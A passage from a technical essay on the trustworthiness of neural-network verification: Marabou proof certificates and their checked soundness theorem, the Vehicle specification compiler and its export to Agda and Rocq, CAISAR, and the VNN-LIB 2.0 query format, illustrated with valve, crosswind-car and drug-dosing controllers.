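Now suppose the forbidden range were 0.5 to 5. The input (0, 1) gives y = 2 − 1 = 1, so the property is false. If a bug in the forward calculation produced the bound f₂ ≤ 0.2, the left side of the same equation would be at most 0.4 − 0 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the checker would accept the certificate even though the property is false.

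Desmartin and colleagues report that Marabou produced no proof for some of their queries, because its preprocessing had already found the contradiction. A user would have to either turn off that preprocessing or trust the verdicts on those queries without a certificate.

### The soundness theorem

When *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) presented the Imandra replacement for Marabou's C++ checker, a correctness proof for the checker as a whole was still future work. Desmartin and colleagues supply it in their 2025 paper. With its side conditions written out, the theorem is:

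> Let A be a matrix, l and u bound vectors, C a list of ReLU constraints and T a proof tree, all with compatible sizes and indices. If check_tree(A, u, l, C, T) returns true, then no vector s satisfies A·s = 0, l ≤ s ≤ u and every constraint in C.

The proof goes by induction on the tree. At a leaf, it needs only one direction of Farkas' lemma, namely that valid weights rule out a solution. If some contradictory systems had no such weights, the checker might fail to certify a few true results, but it would never accept a false one.

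At a split, the proof must show that every solution of the parent query is also a solution of one of its two branches. If s satisfies a ReLU constraint and the equation for its a-variable, then either z is negative and f = 0, which puts s in the inactive branch, or z is at least 0 and a = 0, which puts it in the active branch. So if neither branch has a solution, the parent has none. The checker also handles splits on a single variable ("x is at most 3" or "x is at least 3"), where the argument is shorter.

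The theorem quantifies over matrices, vectors and lists, with no variable for a network or a property, so it would hold even for a matrix of random numbers. Earlier in the paper, Desmartin and colleagues define the verification problem as a triple ⟨N, P, Q⟩ of network, input property and output property, and describe how a verifier builds the tuple from it. Marabou does this in ordinary code, which the theorem does not cover.

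It also leaves out part of the solver's reasoning. On larger networks, Marabou depends on lemmas that use the ReLUs to tighten bounds. Desmartin and colleagues wrote code in Imandra to check these lemmas but have not yet proved it correct, and they switched off some of the corresponding optimisations for their experiments. Results that involve activations that are not piecewise linear cannot be checked either, because Marabou produces no proofs for the approximations it uses on them.

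The experiments used two small networks, a collision predictor with 137 ReLUs and a robot controller with 32. The authors ran both checkers on the 456 of Marabou's 506 certificates that were smaller than 5 MB. Neither checker rejected any.

| Average time per query | Collision predictor | Robot controller |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou finds "unsat" | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
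| Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Checking in Imandra thus takes almost five times as long as solving, and thousands of times as long as the C++ check on the first network. The authors suspect that this is because the checker uses exact arithmetic and plain lists, which are good for proofs but slow. Neither problem looks fundamental. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues also make certificates smaller by removing lemmas that the final contradiction never uses. Their best method cuts proof size by 37 to 82 percent on average, depending on the benchmark, and checking time by 30 to 88 percent. It adds 7 to 20 percent to the solver's running time.

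### A second proof for a simplified network

Supporters of this view can also extend the proof back towards the files, one step at a time. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) does this for abstraction, in which a verifier replaces a network with a smaller one that is easier to analyse. Before this work, proof-producing verifiers could not use abstraction, because a certificate about the small network proves nothing about the large one.

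Their method relies on the tool CORA, which merges neurons with similar ranges. Suppose one neuron's output is between 0.9 and 1.0, another's is between 0.95 and 1.05, and a neuron in the next layer adds twice the first and subtracts the second. The first two together contribute between 2 × 0.9 − 1.05 = 0.75 and 2 × 1.0 − 0.95 = 1.05. CORA deletes both and gives the next neuron the interval from 0.75 to 1.05 in their place. For each input, the smaller network returns a set of outputs that always contains the true one, so if no output in the set is forbidden, the true output isn't either.

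A full certificate has two parts. One proves that the query about the small network f̂ has no solution. The other proves that if the query about f̂ has no solution, then the query about the original network f has none either. When the solver finds a counterexample for f̂ that f does not share, the algorithm refines the small network and tries again. The algorithm produces proofs only after an "unsat" result, so the early attempts can use any verifier, including a fast one that produces no certificates.

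The second part requires that the simplification not lose a violation, which is condition (ii) from the first section applied to a single step. The same pattern could in principle cover preprocessing, where the larger query is the one before preprocessing and the smaller is the one after.

The "original network" here is the function that takes x through the layers by hₖ = φₖ(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ), with real-valued weights Wₖ and constants bₖ and an activation function φₖ. It is a mathematical object, already extracted from whatever file contained it. The second proof therefore goes back only to the weights and does not cover the ONNX file or the program that will run in the car or aircraft. The extra part also adds a translation step, because a network with interval constants is not standard and has to be rewritten before Marabou can take it. Elboher and colleagues describe their paper as work in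 progress and had not yet measured how much the smaller networks save.

### A correct proof about the wrong query

None of this answers the objection that a sound checker will accept a sound proof about the wrong query. Cordeiro and colleagues distinguish the trained network, f, from its ONNX translation, f*, and point out that verifiers reason about f*. Isac and Katz are among them, so at least some of the people behind Marabou's certificates accept the point. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend the soundness theorem to "DNN verification queries", by which they presumably mean the triple ⟨N, P, Q⟩, since the theorem already covers the tuple. After that they want a certified compiler from Vehicle, a language for writing properties in a more readable form. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (May 2026) still listed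 the connection between Vehicle and solver certificates as future work, though one expected to be seamless.

Until someone builds that connection, the best reply is that testing can cover the front end, which is a good reply for the network part of the query. A tester can repeat the first vacuity test from the previous section on many random inputs from the intended region, comparing every hidden value with the query's equations, ReLUs and bounds. In the example above, the faulty bound f₂ ≤ 0.2 fails whenever x₂ exceeds x₁ by more than 0.2. This happens for 32 percent of random inputs, so a few dozen tries would almost certainly expose the fault.

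The reply is weaker when the error is small. If the bug had produced f₂ ≤ 0.99, only one random input in 20,000 would reveal it, and in a network with hundreds of inputs random sampling may never come near the extreme values. The reason for having certificates is to catch rare numerical mistakes that tests miss. The computed bounds are deductions, much like the ones the solver makes later, and it is hard to see why the proof should begin after them. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* comes closer to a consistent position, because each bound-propagation step in its scheme also produces a certificate.

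The output constraints need a different test, because a true property has no violations to try. The tester can swap in a network whose output is known. For the valve in the first section, this would be one that always returns 0.3, which is in the forbidden range. The verifier should report a violation, and if it reports "unsat", the query is wrong. This would catch the missing "or" from the previous section. If the forbidden region has several parts, the tester needs at least one such network for each part, and must take the parts from the written requirement, not the VNN-LIB file.

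These tests take little compute and could run alongside every verification. A test suite run once before the tool's release gives much less assurance, because it covers only the operators, shapes and properties the developer thought of, whereas the certificate is specific to the query being verified.

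## Second view: write the property once and compile it for every tool

An engineer can check a query against a requirement only if the requirement is written precisely. The developers of Vehicle, a specification language with its own compiler, think people should write the property once, in metres or degrees, and let the compiler generate every other version.

In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that engineers use a machine learning framework to train the network, a verifier to check it, and a proof assistant to reason about the rest of the system. Each tool has its own input format, so engineers usually write the property three times and can judge only informally whether the versions agree.

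A mistake in the training version of the property mostly wastes time, because the network learns the wrong thing and will probably fail verification. A mismatch between the verifier's version and the proof assistant's is more dangerous. If the verifier checks a steering controller for sensor readings up to 3 metres, while the safety proof assumes good behaviour up to 3.25 metres, both tools report success even though the controller was never checked between 3 and 3.25 metres.

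### Three lemmas and the embedding gap

Suppose a program s uses a neural network f to compute real-world results from real-world quantities, for example steering commands from sensor readings. Networks learn best from numbers on a small common scale, so an embedding function e converts the quantities into network inputs, and an unembedding function u converts the network's outputs into real-world results. The program therefore uses u ∘ f ∘ e, which applies e first, then f, then u.

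The proof needs three properties. The system property Ψ is about the whole program ("the car stays on the road"). The solution property Φ is about the converted network, in real-world units. The network property Ξ is about f alone, on the network's own scale. Three lemmas connect them:

```
system lemma     for every function h:   Φ(h) implies Ψ(s(h))
linking lemma    for every network g:    Ξ(g) implies Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e)
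network lemma    Ξ(f)
```

The network lemma and the linking lemma together give Φ(u ∘ f ∘ e), and the system lemma then gives Ψ for the finished program.

The system lemma contains no particular network, so it suits a proof assistant, while the network lemma suits a verifier. Daggitt and colleagues report that specialised solvers have handled networks with up to millions of neurons, while the largest network anyone had verified purely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred.

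Neither verifiers nor proof assistants are well suited to proving the linking lemma. Verifiers cannot reason about arbitrary code in e and u, or about discrete quantities. A proof assistant can, but someone would first have to write out Ξ by hand, in unitless numbers, for possibly tens of thousands of inputs. Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical method for proving the lemma the embedding gap. In Vehicle, the user writes only Φ, e and u, and the compiler derives Ξ, so whether the linking lemma holds depends on the compiler.

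### A car in a crosswind

Their example adapts a problem that Boyer, Green and Moore published in 1990, in which the controller was an ordinary program. A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. At each time step the wind speed changes by at most 1, and a sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25 metres. The controller receives the current and previous readings and outputs y, the change in the car's sideways velocity. The system property is that the car never leaves the road.

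The solution property concerns readings between −3.25 and 3.25 metres. For these, the controller must satisfy

−1.25 < y + 2·current − previous < 1.25.

The expression 2·current − previous predicts the next reading if the car keeps drifting as it did in the last step. After readings of 1 and 1.5 metres, the prediction is 2, so the controller should output roughly −2 to bring the car back to the centre. The condition allows any output between −3.25 and −0.75.

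The network has three layers and takes inputs between 0 and 1. The embedding function maps readings from −4 to 4 metres onto that scale by adding 4 and dividing by 8. The unembedding function changes nothing. In Vehicle, the property looks roughly like this:

```
type Readings = Tensor Real [2]
current  = 0
previous = 1

@network
controller : Readings -> Tensor Real [1]

scale : Readings -> Readings
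scale p = foreach i . (p ! i + 4) / 8

inRange : Readings -> Bool
inRange p = forall i . -3.25 <= p ! i <= 3.25

@property
safe : Bool
safe = forall p . inRange p =>
  -1.25 < controller (scale p) ! 0
          + 2 * (p ! current) - (p ! previous) < 1.25
```

The exclamation mark selects an element, so `p ! current` is the current reading. Someone who knows cars and roads but not verification tools can check every number here except those in the scaling line.

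### What the language checks and what it leaves open

Vehicle has dependent types, meaning a type can contain a value, here a size. The type "Tensor Real [2]" describes a list of exactly two numbers. If p has this type, the type checker rejects p ! 2, because the list has only positions 0 and 1. It also rejects a network declaration whose sizes do not match how the property uses the network.

However, metres and scaled numbers have the same type, so a specification would still type-check if its author forgot to call the scaling function. Defining separate type names for the two would not prevent this, because the keyword "type" only introduces another name for an existing type. The car specification in the Vehicle tutorial chapter *Exporting to Agda* has no scaling step. It suits a network that takes metres, and a user who paired it with the network described above would verify the wrong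 region.

Four kinds of declaration connect a specification to the outside world. "@network" introduces a network by its type alone. "@parameter" introduces a number, such as the permitted distance ε in a robustness property. "@dataset" introduces a larger collection, such as the images around which a classifier should be robust. "@property" marks a statement that the network must satisfy. The user supplies the network and dataset files and the parameter values when running the compiler.

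*Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on a drug-delivery controller, uses dataset declarations to load its scaling statistics from the files that training used. This removes one chance of a copying error, but the meaning of the property then depends on those files, which somebody has to check along with the specification.

### From metres to two queries

Write p₀ and p₁ for the current and previous readings in metres, and x₀ and x₁ for the same readings on the network's scale. The limits of the input region become

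```
(−3.25 + 4) / 8 = 0.09375        (3.25 + 4) / 8 = 0.90625
```

Solving x = (p + 4)/8 for p gives p = 8x − 4. Substituting this into the output condition gives

```
y + 2p₀ − p₁ = y + 2(8x₀ − 4) − (8x₁ − 4)
             = y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4
```

The property requires this to lie strictly between −1.25 and 1.25. A violation is therefore a run where it is at most −1.25 or at least 1.25, and the compiler writes one query for each alternative, moving the 4 to the other side:

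```
both queries:   0.09375 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.90625      0.09375 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.90625

query 1:         16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤  2.75     (from −1.25 + 4)
query 2:        −16x₀ + 8x₁ − y ≤ −5.25     (from  1.25 + 4, signs reversed)
```

The property holds exactly when neither query has a solution. The user never writes the negation, so cannot make two of the mistakes described earlier, leaving out the "or" and forgetting to negate the property. Vehicle stores the queries as the leaves of a tree whose inner nodes are "and" and "or", sends them to Marabou one at a time, and combines the answers.

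If Marabou finds a solution, Vehicle converts it back to sensor readings in metres. For example, x₀ = 0.5 and x₁ = 0.09375 become a current reading of 0 metres and a previous reading of −3.25 metres. An engineer can then try these readings on the real controller, which is the full replay that catches a false alarm. Vehicle's conversion uses the scaling from the specification, so the engineer should pass the readings in metres through the car's own code and not reuse the x values.

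Scaling mistakes tend to be easy to detect with this property, because the condition compares the output with the unscaled readings. If the ONNX file already contains the scaling as its first layer and the specification scales as well, the network treats a reading of 3.25 metres as 0.91 metres and steers far too gently. Marabou then returns a counterexample even for an ideal controller. A property that only limited the size of the output would not reveal the mistake in this way.

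### Eliminating the real-world variables

The general procedure interleaves two steps. Normalisation replaces each defined name with its definition and carries out every calculation that doesn't depend on unknown values, until only comparisons, logical connectives, quantifiers and calls to the network remain. The compiler then introduces variables for the inputs and outputs of each network call and eliminates the real-world variables, because a verifier accepts constraints only on the network's inputs and outputs.

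In the car example each reading has its own equation, p = 8x − 4, and the compiler can simply substitute. This is Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations. It is not enough when a specification has more real-world variables than equations. Suppose the engineers had described the readings through their causes, a true position q between −3 and 3 metres and a sensor error d between −0.25 and 0.25. The equation for one reading is then 8x − 4 = q + d. Gaussian elimination removes q by writing it as 8x − 4 − d, which leaves d with two lower and two upper limits:

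```
−0.25 ≤ d       8x − 7 ≤ d
d ≤ 0.25        d ≤ 8x − 1
```

Fourier–Motzkin elimination removes d by requiring every lower limit to be at most every upper limit. Two of the four combinations are always true. The other two are

```
−0.25 ≤ 8x − 1    so   x ≥ 0.09375
8x − 7 ≤ 0.25     so   x ≤ 0.90625
```

which are the same limits as before. A suitable d exists for a given x exactly when these inequalities hold, so the step neither loses a violation nor adds a false one.

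Fourier–Motzkin elimination can require a lot of computation. Ten lower limits and ten upper limits on a variable produce a hundred combinations, and the next elimination starts from those. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) describes the full algorithm and claims that its running time grows as slowly as possible for a broad class of common specifications. The algorithm produces queries in VNN-LIB 2.0 so that verifiers other than Marabou can read them.

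The algorithm is also numerically sound, according to the same paper. This matters because few converted limits have an exact binary form, as 0.09375 (3/32) does. Vehicle's changelog lists more precise constants in the queries among the improvements in version 0.10.0.

The compiler can turn the same specification into a loss function for training, which measures how badly the network violates the property. Under one translation, the upper half of the car's condition becomes max(0, y + 2p₀ − p₁ − 1.25). If y + 2p₀ − p₁ equals 1.5, the penalty is 0.25. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty over a sample of readings. This doesn't guarantee that the trained network satisfies the property, so the network must still be verified.

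### Specifications that the compiler rejects

Vehicle can't expand the kinds of query Marabou accepts. Marabou takes linear constraints and looks for one set of values that satisfies them, which limits Vehicle specifications in two ways.

The constraints must be linear. The car's scaling is linear, but the compiler would reject a scaling that takes the logarithm of an input. Vehicle therefore closes the embedding gap only for conversions that it can reduce to linear pieces. The property must also not mix "for all" and "there exists" in a way that remains after negation. An example is "for every current reading there is a previous reading at which the controller outputs 0". A violation would be a current reading for which no previous reading makes the controller output 0, and a search for a single solution cannot establish that.

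Some specifications run to more than 300 lines, so an error message alone would not help much. To find the cause, Vehicle runs its type checker a second time with different rules, which track whether each expression is linear. A variable times a constant is linear, but the product of two variables is not. Vehicle then uses the record of how the checker applied these rules to find the line that introduced the problem.

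*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, a 2026 paper by Vehicle's developers, describes a drug controller with a property that Vehicle can't handle directly. The controller's network recommends a dose of the antibiotic vancomycin, and the patient's current concentration plus the peak added by the new dose must not exceed a limit. The peak depends on two exponentials, so the engineers supply upper and lower bounds for them as parameters and later prove in the proof assistant Rocq that the bounds are correct.

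Marabou also has limited support for strict inequalities. The negation of "at most the limit" is "greater than the limit", which is strict, so the authors had to adapt their specification. The main text of the paper states the property with "at most". The generated Rocq file in its appendix instead states that the dose must be below 0.001 if the concentration is in the top one percent of the permitted range, and that the dose must always be greater than zero. For a patient exactly at the limit of 30, a positive dose raises the peak above 30 by at most about 0.00004, which is far too little to matter medically. But as printed, these statements do not imply the condition that the paper's safety theorem assumes. The difference appeared where people rewrote a property by hand to suit a solver.

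### The verdict returns to Agda

Once Marabou has found no solution to either query, the result has to reach the proof assistant, where the rest of the argument is. For Agda this takes two commands:

```
vehicle verify --specification car.vcl --network controller:car.onnx
               --verifier Marabou --cache car-result

vehicle export --target Agda --cache car-result --output CarSpec.agda
```

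The first command compiles the queries, runs Marabou and saves the outcome in a folder, the cache. The second reads the cache and writes an Agda file. Apart from imports and definitions, that file contains

```
postulate controller : Readings → Tensor ℚ (1 ∷ [])

safe : ∀ p → InRange p → SafeOutput p
safe = checkSpecification ...
```

The first line introduces the controller as a postulate, a name with a type and no definition. In Agda the controller could be any function that takes two numbers and returns one, so Agda can't compute its output for a given reading. The numbers are fractions (ℚ) because Agda's standard library has no standard representation of the real numbers. This is sound as long as the network contains no operations, such as tanh, that turn fractions into irrational numbers.

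The remaining lines state the solution property and fill in its proof with a macro, a small program that Agda runs while checking the file. According to the Vehicle user manual page *Exporting a specification to an ITP*, the macro calls the command "vehicle validate", which looks up the stored verdict. Vehicle avoids rerunning Marabou because Agda users recheck their files several times a minute.

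To detect outdated results, Vehicle stores the location of every network and dataset file along with its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. If someone retrains the network and overwrites the ONNX file, the new hash won't match the stored one and the Agda proof should fail. According to the manual, however, Agda calls the macro only when it first checks the generated file or when that file changes, so it can miss a new network within a single session.

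If the user runs the export command without a cache, Vehicle turns every property into a postulate as well. The exported file looks much the same to anyone who imports it, but nothing links it to a verification run.

A hash shows that the file on disk is still the one Vehicle processed, but not that Vehicle read it correctly or that the car runs the same network. As the manual describes it, "vehicle validate" also does not compare the Agda statement with the queries that Marabou solved. The generated Agda file begins with a warning not to edit it by hand. If someone widened the range in that file to 3.5 metres, the stored verdict would not cover the new statement.

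### The road-safety theorem

The final theorem is about a model of the car in Agda. Daggitt (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, a set of talk slides, gives it as

```
finalState-onRoad : ∀ xs → All ValidObservation xs → OnRoad (finalState xs)
```

Here xs is a list of observations, each with a change in wind speed and a sensor error. An observation is valid if the change is at most 1 and the error at most 0.25, in either direction. The car is on the road if its position is within 3 metres of the centre line. The list can have any length, so the theorem covers every future time step.

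The proof shows why the solution property has the numbers it does. Let q₀, q₁ and q₂ be three successive positions, d₀ and d₁ the sensor errors at the first two, and g the latest change in wind speed. In the model, each step adds the car's velocity and the wind speed to its position. The last movement, q₂ − q₁, is therefore the previous movement, q₁ − q₀, plus the controller's output y plus g, so

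```
q₂ = 2q₁ − q₀ + y + g
```

The current reading is r₁ = q₁ + d₁ and the previous one is r₀ = q₀ + d₀. Replacing the positions with readings gives

```
q₂ = (y + 2r₁ − r₀) − 2d₁ + d₀ + g
```

The bracket is the expression in the solution property, so its absolute value is less than 1.25. The other terms contribute at most 0.5, 0.25 and 1, so the total is less than 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 3 and the car stays on the road. The argument needs readings within 3.25 metres, which holds if the last two positions were within 3 metres. Induction over the list extends the result to every step for a car that starts, for example, at rest in the middle of the road with no wind.

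This proof is a good test of the specification because it exposes mistakes that the verifier accepts. If the author had mistyped the upper limit as 2.25, or had set the lower limit above the upper one so that no reading satisfied both, the exported property would be too weak and the induction would fail.

The induction doesn't test the compiler, though. The Agda file contains the property as the user wrote it, so the induction would succeed even if Marabou had solved queries that didn't match that property. It doesn't test the scaling function either, since the proof uses only the scaling and controller combined.

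### Which proof assistants Vehicle supports

Agda was the first target, mainly because the developers knew it well. The 2026 paper on compositional verification describes four, and they handle the verified property in different ways:

| Proof assistant | The network | The verified property | Link to the stored result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agda | Postulate | Macro supplies the proof | Yes, through file hashes |
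| Rocq | Parameter without a definition | Axiom, or a lemma if the user supplies the cache | Only for the lemma |
| Isabelle/HOL | Fixed parameter of a locale | Assumption of the locale | None |
| Imandra | Function without a definition | Axiom | None |

The documentation is less complete. Vehicle's manual has a section on Isabelle, but its July 2026 option list for the export command includes only Agda and Rocq. Imandra appears in the research paper but not among the documented targets. Agda and Rocq are therefore the safest choices today, and the only two that can check whether the stored result is out of date.

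A locale in Isabelle is a named collection of assumptions. Theorems proved inside it hold for every network that satisfies the assumptions, so a reader can see that they are conditional. An axiom in Rocq or Imandra is easier to overlook because a theorem that uses it looks like any other. If someone later proves the assumed property for a concrete function in Isabelle, the conditional theorems become theorems about that function. The 2026 paper suggests this as a way to bring in solver certificates.

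None of these files contains a proof about the network itself that Isabelle, Rocq, Agda or Imandra has checked. The trusted computing base for the road theorem includes Vehicle's compiler, its file readers, the cache and Marabou.

### How far anyone has proved the compiler correct

Daggitt and colleagues defined a formal meaning for Vehicle's core language and for the outputs it produces for training and verification. They then proved in Agda that both translations are sound and that the loss function and the queries are logically equivalent "in some general sense". They did not formalise the export to proof assistants.

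The README for Vehicle's Agda formalisation gives a narrower description. Its language, MiniVehicle, has functions, linear expressions, Boolean constraints and "if", but lacks quantifiers and uninterpreted functions, which would represent a network. The car property needs both. The README may be out of date, but until that is clear, it would be unwise to rely on the proof for properties like this one.

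The proof is about a mathematical description of the compilation procedure, but the compiler that people install is a separate Haskell program. About 60,000 lines of code connect it to training tools and verifiers. According to the changelog, version 0.9.0 introduced a bug that made "forall ... in" and "exists ... in" evaluate incorrectly during verification, and version 0.10.0 fixed it. A soundness proof for the language's design cannot prevent such implementation mistakes.

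The 2026 paper gives a pen-and-paper proof of a separate theorem about the export to proof assistants. In Vehicle, every statement is simply true or false, but Agda and Rocq distinguish between Boolean values, which a program can compute, and propositions, which need a proof. The condition of an "if" must be a Boolean, while "for all readings, the controller is safe" must be a proposition, since no program inside Agda can decide it. The compiler uses its type checker to choose the right form in each place and creates two versions of any function that needs both. The theorem states that the chosen forms mean the same as the original, assuming that the type checker, the constraint solver and the pass that creates the versions are all correct.

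The theorem covers the translation only as far as an intermediate language. For each proof assistant, another 700 to 1,000 lines of Haskell, which the proof doesn't cover, turn that language into text. The printed Rocq file for the car shows what could go wrong in this step. The Agda version of the scaling function computes (p + 4)/8, but the Rocq version has no brackets around the sum, so under Rocq's usual rules it computes p + 4/8, which is p + 0.5. The missing brackets may only be a misprint in the paper.

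If the tool really produced that file, the axiom in it could be false even for a network that satisfies the property. An ideal network would have the output y = 4 − 16x₀ + 8x₁, which equals previous − 2·current on the correct scale, and Marabou would rightly find no violation. Under the Rocq scaling, a current reading of 1 and a previous reading of 0 become 1.5 and 0.5. The output is then −16, and the expression in the property is −14, far outside the permitted range. Rocq could not detect the error because it has no definition of the network. The road-safety proof would still succeed, but it would not apply to the real car.

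The developers accept that their approach adds the compiler to the trusted computing base. They argue that the risk of a mismatch is low in practice, because Vehicle is a deliberately small language and the compiler simplifies specifications before export. This is plausible for the meaning of each construct but less convincing for the compiler's output text, where a single missing bracket is enough to cause a mismatch.

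Values from the command line are another weak point, and no compiler proof would cover them. For the drug controller, the user supplies the rates at which the patient's body absorbs the drug (Ka) and eliminates it (Ke). The command printed in the 2026 paper sets Ka to 3.5 and Ke to 4.5, while the generated Rocq file has 4.5 and 3.5. The printed command may come from a different run. With the Rocq file's values, each unit of the drug raises the peak concentration by about 0.041. With the two rates exchanged, and the bounds on the exponentials exchanged to match, the increase is about 0.032. If the Rocq file's rates are correct for the patient, a query with the rates exchanged would allow doses about 29 percent too large. The specification checks only that both rates are positive and different, which is true in either order. The Rocq file shows the values, so a doctor could compare them with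 the patient's record.

### Why the developers keep Vehicle outside the proof assistant

A compiler inside the proof assistant would avoid the mismatch between two languages. Tools that connect general-purpose solvers to Lean, Isabelle or Rocq usually work this way. The Vehicle developers give several practical reasons against it. PyTorch, a popular framework for training networks, has about 3,500 operators, while earlier attempts to represent trained networks in proof assistants covered three. Compiling a property with very large inputs inside a proof assistant may be too slow. Proof assistants also have no connection to training libraries. Finally, all the work would have to be repeated for each proof assistant.

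Each of Vehicle's four targets takes fewer than 1,000 lines of Haskell in the compiler, plus a companion library in the proof assistant. Most of Vehicle stays the same when a target is added. The drawback is that the network remains a name without a definition, so nobody can reason about its layers. Vehicle's developers know of no practical case that requires such reasoning.

### CAISAR, a different choice of language and tools

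CAISAR also lets users write a property once and send it to several tools, but it builds on WhyML, the existing language of the Why3 program verification platform. The announcement of CAISAR 1.0 describes extensions to WhyML for vectors and datasets. CAISAR evaluates parts of these extensions itself before it calls a prover. CAISAR supports a wider range of provers than Vehicle, whose published examples use Marabou.

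Daggitt and colleagues write that CAISAR and a similar tool, DNNV, concentrate on moving properties between verifiers and do not address the embedding gap or training. The 2026 paper adds that CAISAR cannot export results to a proof assistant. These critics develop a competing tool, but their judgements match the tools' different aims. CAISAR is more useful to an engineer who wants to check a result with another verifier, while one who needs the road-safety theorem has to use something like Vehicle.

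CAISAR can also put part of the specification into the network file. Its language already allowed specifications that involve several networks, but CAISAR could not turn them into prover queries before version 2.0. According to the CAISAR 2.0 announcement, the tool now handles certain patterns by generating a new ONNX file that combines the networks with part of the specification. For instance, to show that a compressed network stays within 0.1 of the original, the file could run both networks and output their difference, so that the verifier only has to check a simple bound. The verifier then works on a file that nobody trained or will deploy. Its certificate supports the intended property only if CAISAR built that file correctly, which a hash of the original networks cannot show.

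CAISAR can also translate an ONNX network into SMT-LIB, which lets general-purpose solvers check the query. These solvers are much slower on networks than specialised verifiers, but an engineer could compare the two verdicts on a small network. A disagreement would expose an error in one of the two routes. Both routes depend on how CAISAR interprets the WhyML text, so a mistake in that step would give the same wrong verdict twice.

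## Third view: give the query format a formal meaning

A compiler such as Vehicle's produces a text file, so a proof that the compiler is correct needs a definition of what that text means. Daggitt and colleagues wrote their own definition for their Agda proof. If a solver's developers used a different one, both teams could prove their programs correct and the verdicts could still be wrong.

Roy and colleagues therefore want a shared definition first. Without one, they argue, nobody can prove a solver, a compiler or a query optimiser correct, and the lack of one also holds back work on certificates. A complete proof would join three results:

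```
compiler:  if the written specification is false, the query has a solution
reader:    if the query has a solution, so do the constraints in memory
checker:   the constraints in memory have no solution
```

Together, these lines imply that the written specification is true. Desmartin and colleagues proved the theorem behind the third line for Marabou's proof trees. The first two lines both refer to "the query", so they can be combined only if both use the same definition of a solution.

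### Four faults in VNN-LIB 1.0

Roy and colleagues object that version 1.0 has no formal syntax, can express too little, has no types and has no semantics.

The missing syntax is the easiest gap to see. Demarchi and colleagues describe the 2023 format through one worked example and two notations for the elements of a grid. They say variable names must match the names in the ONNX file, whereas Roy and colleagues describe a convention based on the letters X and Y. Demarchi and colleagues also number the elements of an input of size n from X_0 to X_n, which is one element too many.

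Tool developers filled the gaps themselves. *vnnlib*, an early Python reader, was designed to accept everything that an example script for VNN-COMP accepted, so the script was in effect the definition for its users. *TorchVNNLIB* first compares each file with five common layouts, which cover about 90 percent of the files in circulation. Ladner and colleagues report that every tool had its own parser and that the parsers accepted slightly different languages. Even experts describe version 1.0 differently. Ladner and colleagues write that it could not express linear arithmetic constraints, while Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0.

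The second fault is that a version 1.0 query covers one network with one input and one output. Many useful properties compare two runs, for example "a higher pressure never makes the valve close further". Until now, people have expressed such properties by merging two copies of the network into one ONNX file, as CAISAR does. Nobody deploys the merged file, and, as Roy and colleagues point out, the solver cannot reuse results about one copy for the other.

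The third fault is that users cannot state which kind of arithmetic the solver should reason about. The valve's version 1.0 file declares every variable as "Real", although the ONNX file stores floating-point numbers. The fourth fault is that there is no rule for turning a query into a precise mathematical problem.

### The valve in version 2.0

The first public draft dates from July 2025, when Daggitt (2025), in *Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard*, asked the field for its views. Two of his master's students were developing it with help from the team behind version 1.0, and the formal semantics was still in progress. Daggitt announced the finished standard in December 2025. Apart from a first line that gives the version number, the valve query now looks like this:

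```
(declare-network valve
  (declare-input  X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] 2.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 3.0))
(assert (>= X[0,1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 1.0))
(assert (>= Y[0,0] 0.25))
(assert (<= Y[0,0] 0.5))
```

The declaration describes the network's interface but does not specify its ONNX file or internal structure. The user pairs the name "valve" with a file when starting the solver. The names X and Y don't have to appear in the ONNX file, so the query remains usable if exporting the network again renames everything.

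A network can have several inputs and outputs of different types, such as an image and a short list of facts about it. A query can also constrain values inside the network. The line

```
(declare-hidden Z float32 [1,128] "hidden")
```

gives the name Z to the 128 numbers that the ONNX file calls "hidden". This is the one place where the query depends on a name in the file.

The monotonicity property for the valve needs two copies of the network:

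```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))

(declare-network g (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  U float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output V float32 [1,1]))

(assert (<= X[0,0] U[0,0]))     ; U has the higher pressure
(assert (== X[0,1] U[0,1]))     ; same temperature
(assert (>  Y[0,0] V[0,0]))     ; but the valve opens less
```

The phrase "equal-to f" means that both declarations refer to the same model file, so it isn't enough for two files to compute the same function. The solver can then reuse bounds from one copy for the other. A second phrase, "isomorphic-to", covers networks with the same graph but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

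### What the typing rules require

The rules on shapes and indices catch some misplaced elements, as the discussion of encoding errors showed. Other rules concern number types. The two sides of a comparison must have the same type, as must all terms of a sum. The standard makes no exception for safe conversions, so a query can't add a 16-bit number to a 32-bit one. A constant must also belong to the type of the expression around it, which would normally rule out comparing an integer variable with 0.5.

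For "equal-to", the two declarations must agree on the types and shapes of all inputs and outputs, and of any hidden values that have the same name in both. For "isomorphic-to", only the shapes must agree, because a compressed network may use smaller number types. Neither phrase may refer to a declaration that contains one of these phrases, which prevents chained and circular references.

The rules for types and for isomorphic networks work poorly together in one case. Suppose an engineer wants to show that a compressed network's output stays within 0.1 of the original's. If the original returns 32-bit floating-point numbers and the compressed one returns 8-bit integers, the solver may treat the two as isomorphic, but no assertion can compare their outputs. The engineer has to either add a conversion at the end of the compressed network, which changes the file, or declare everything as "real".

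### What a query means

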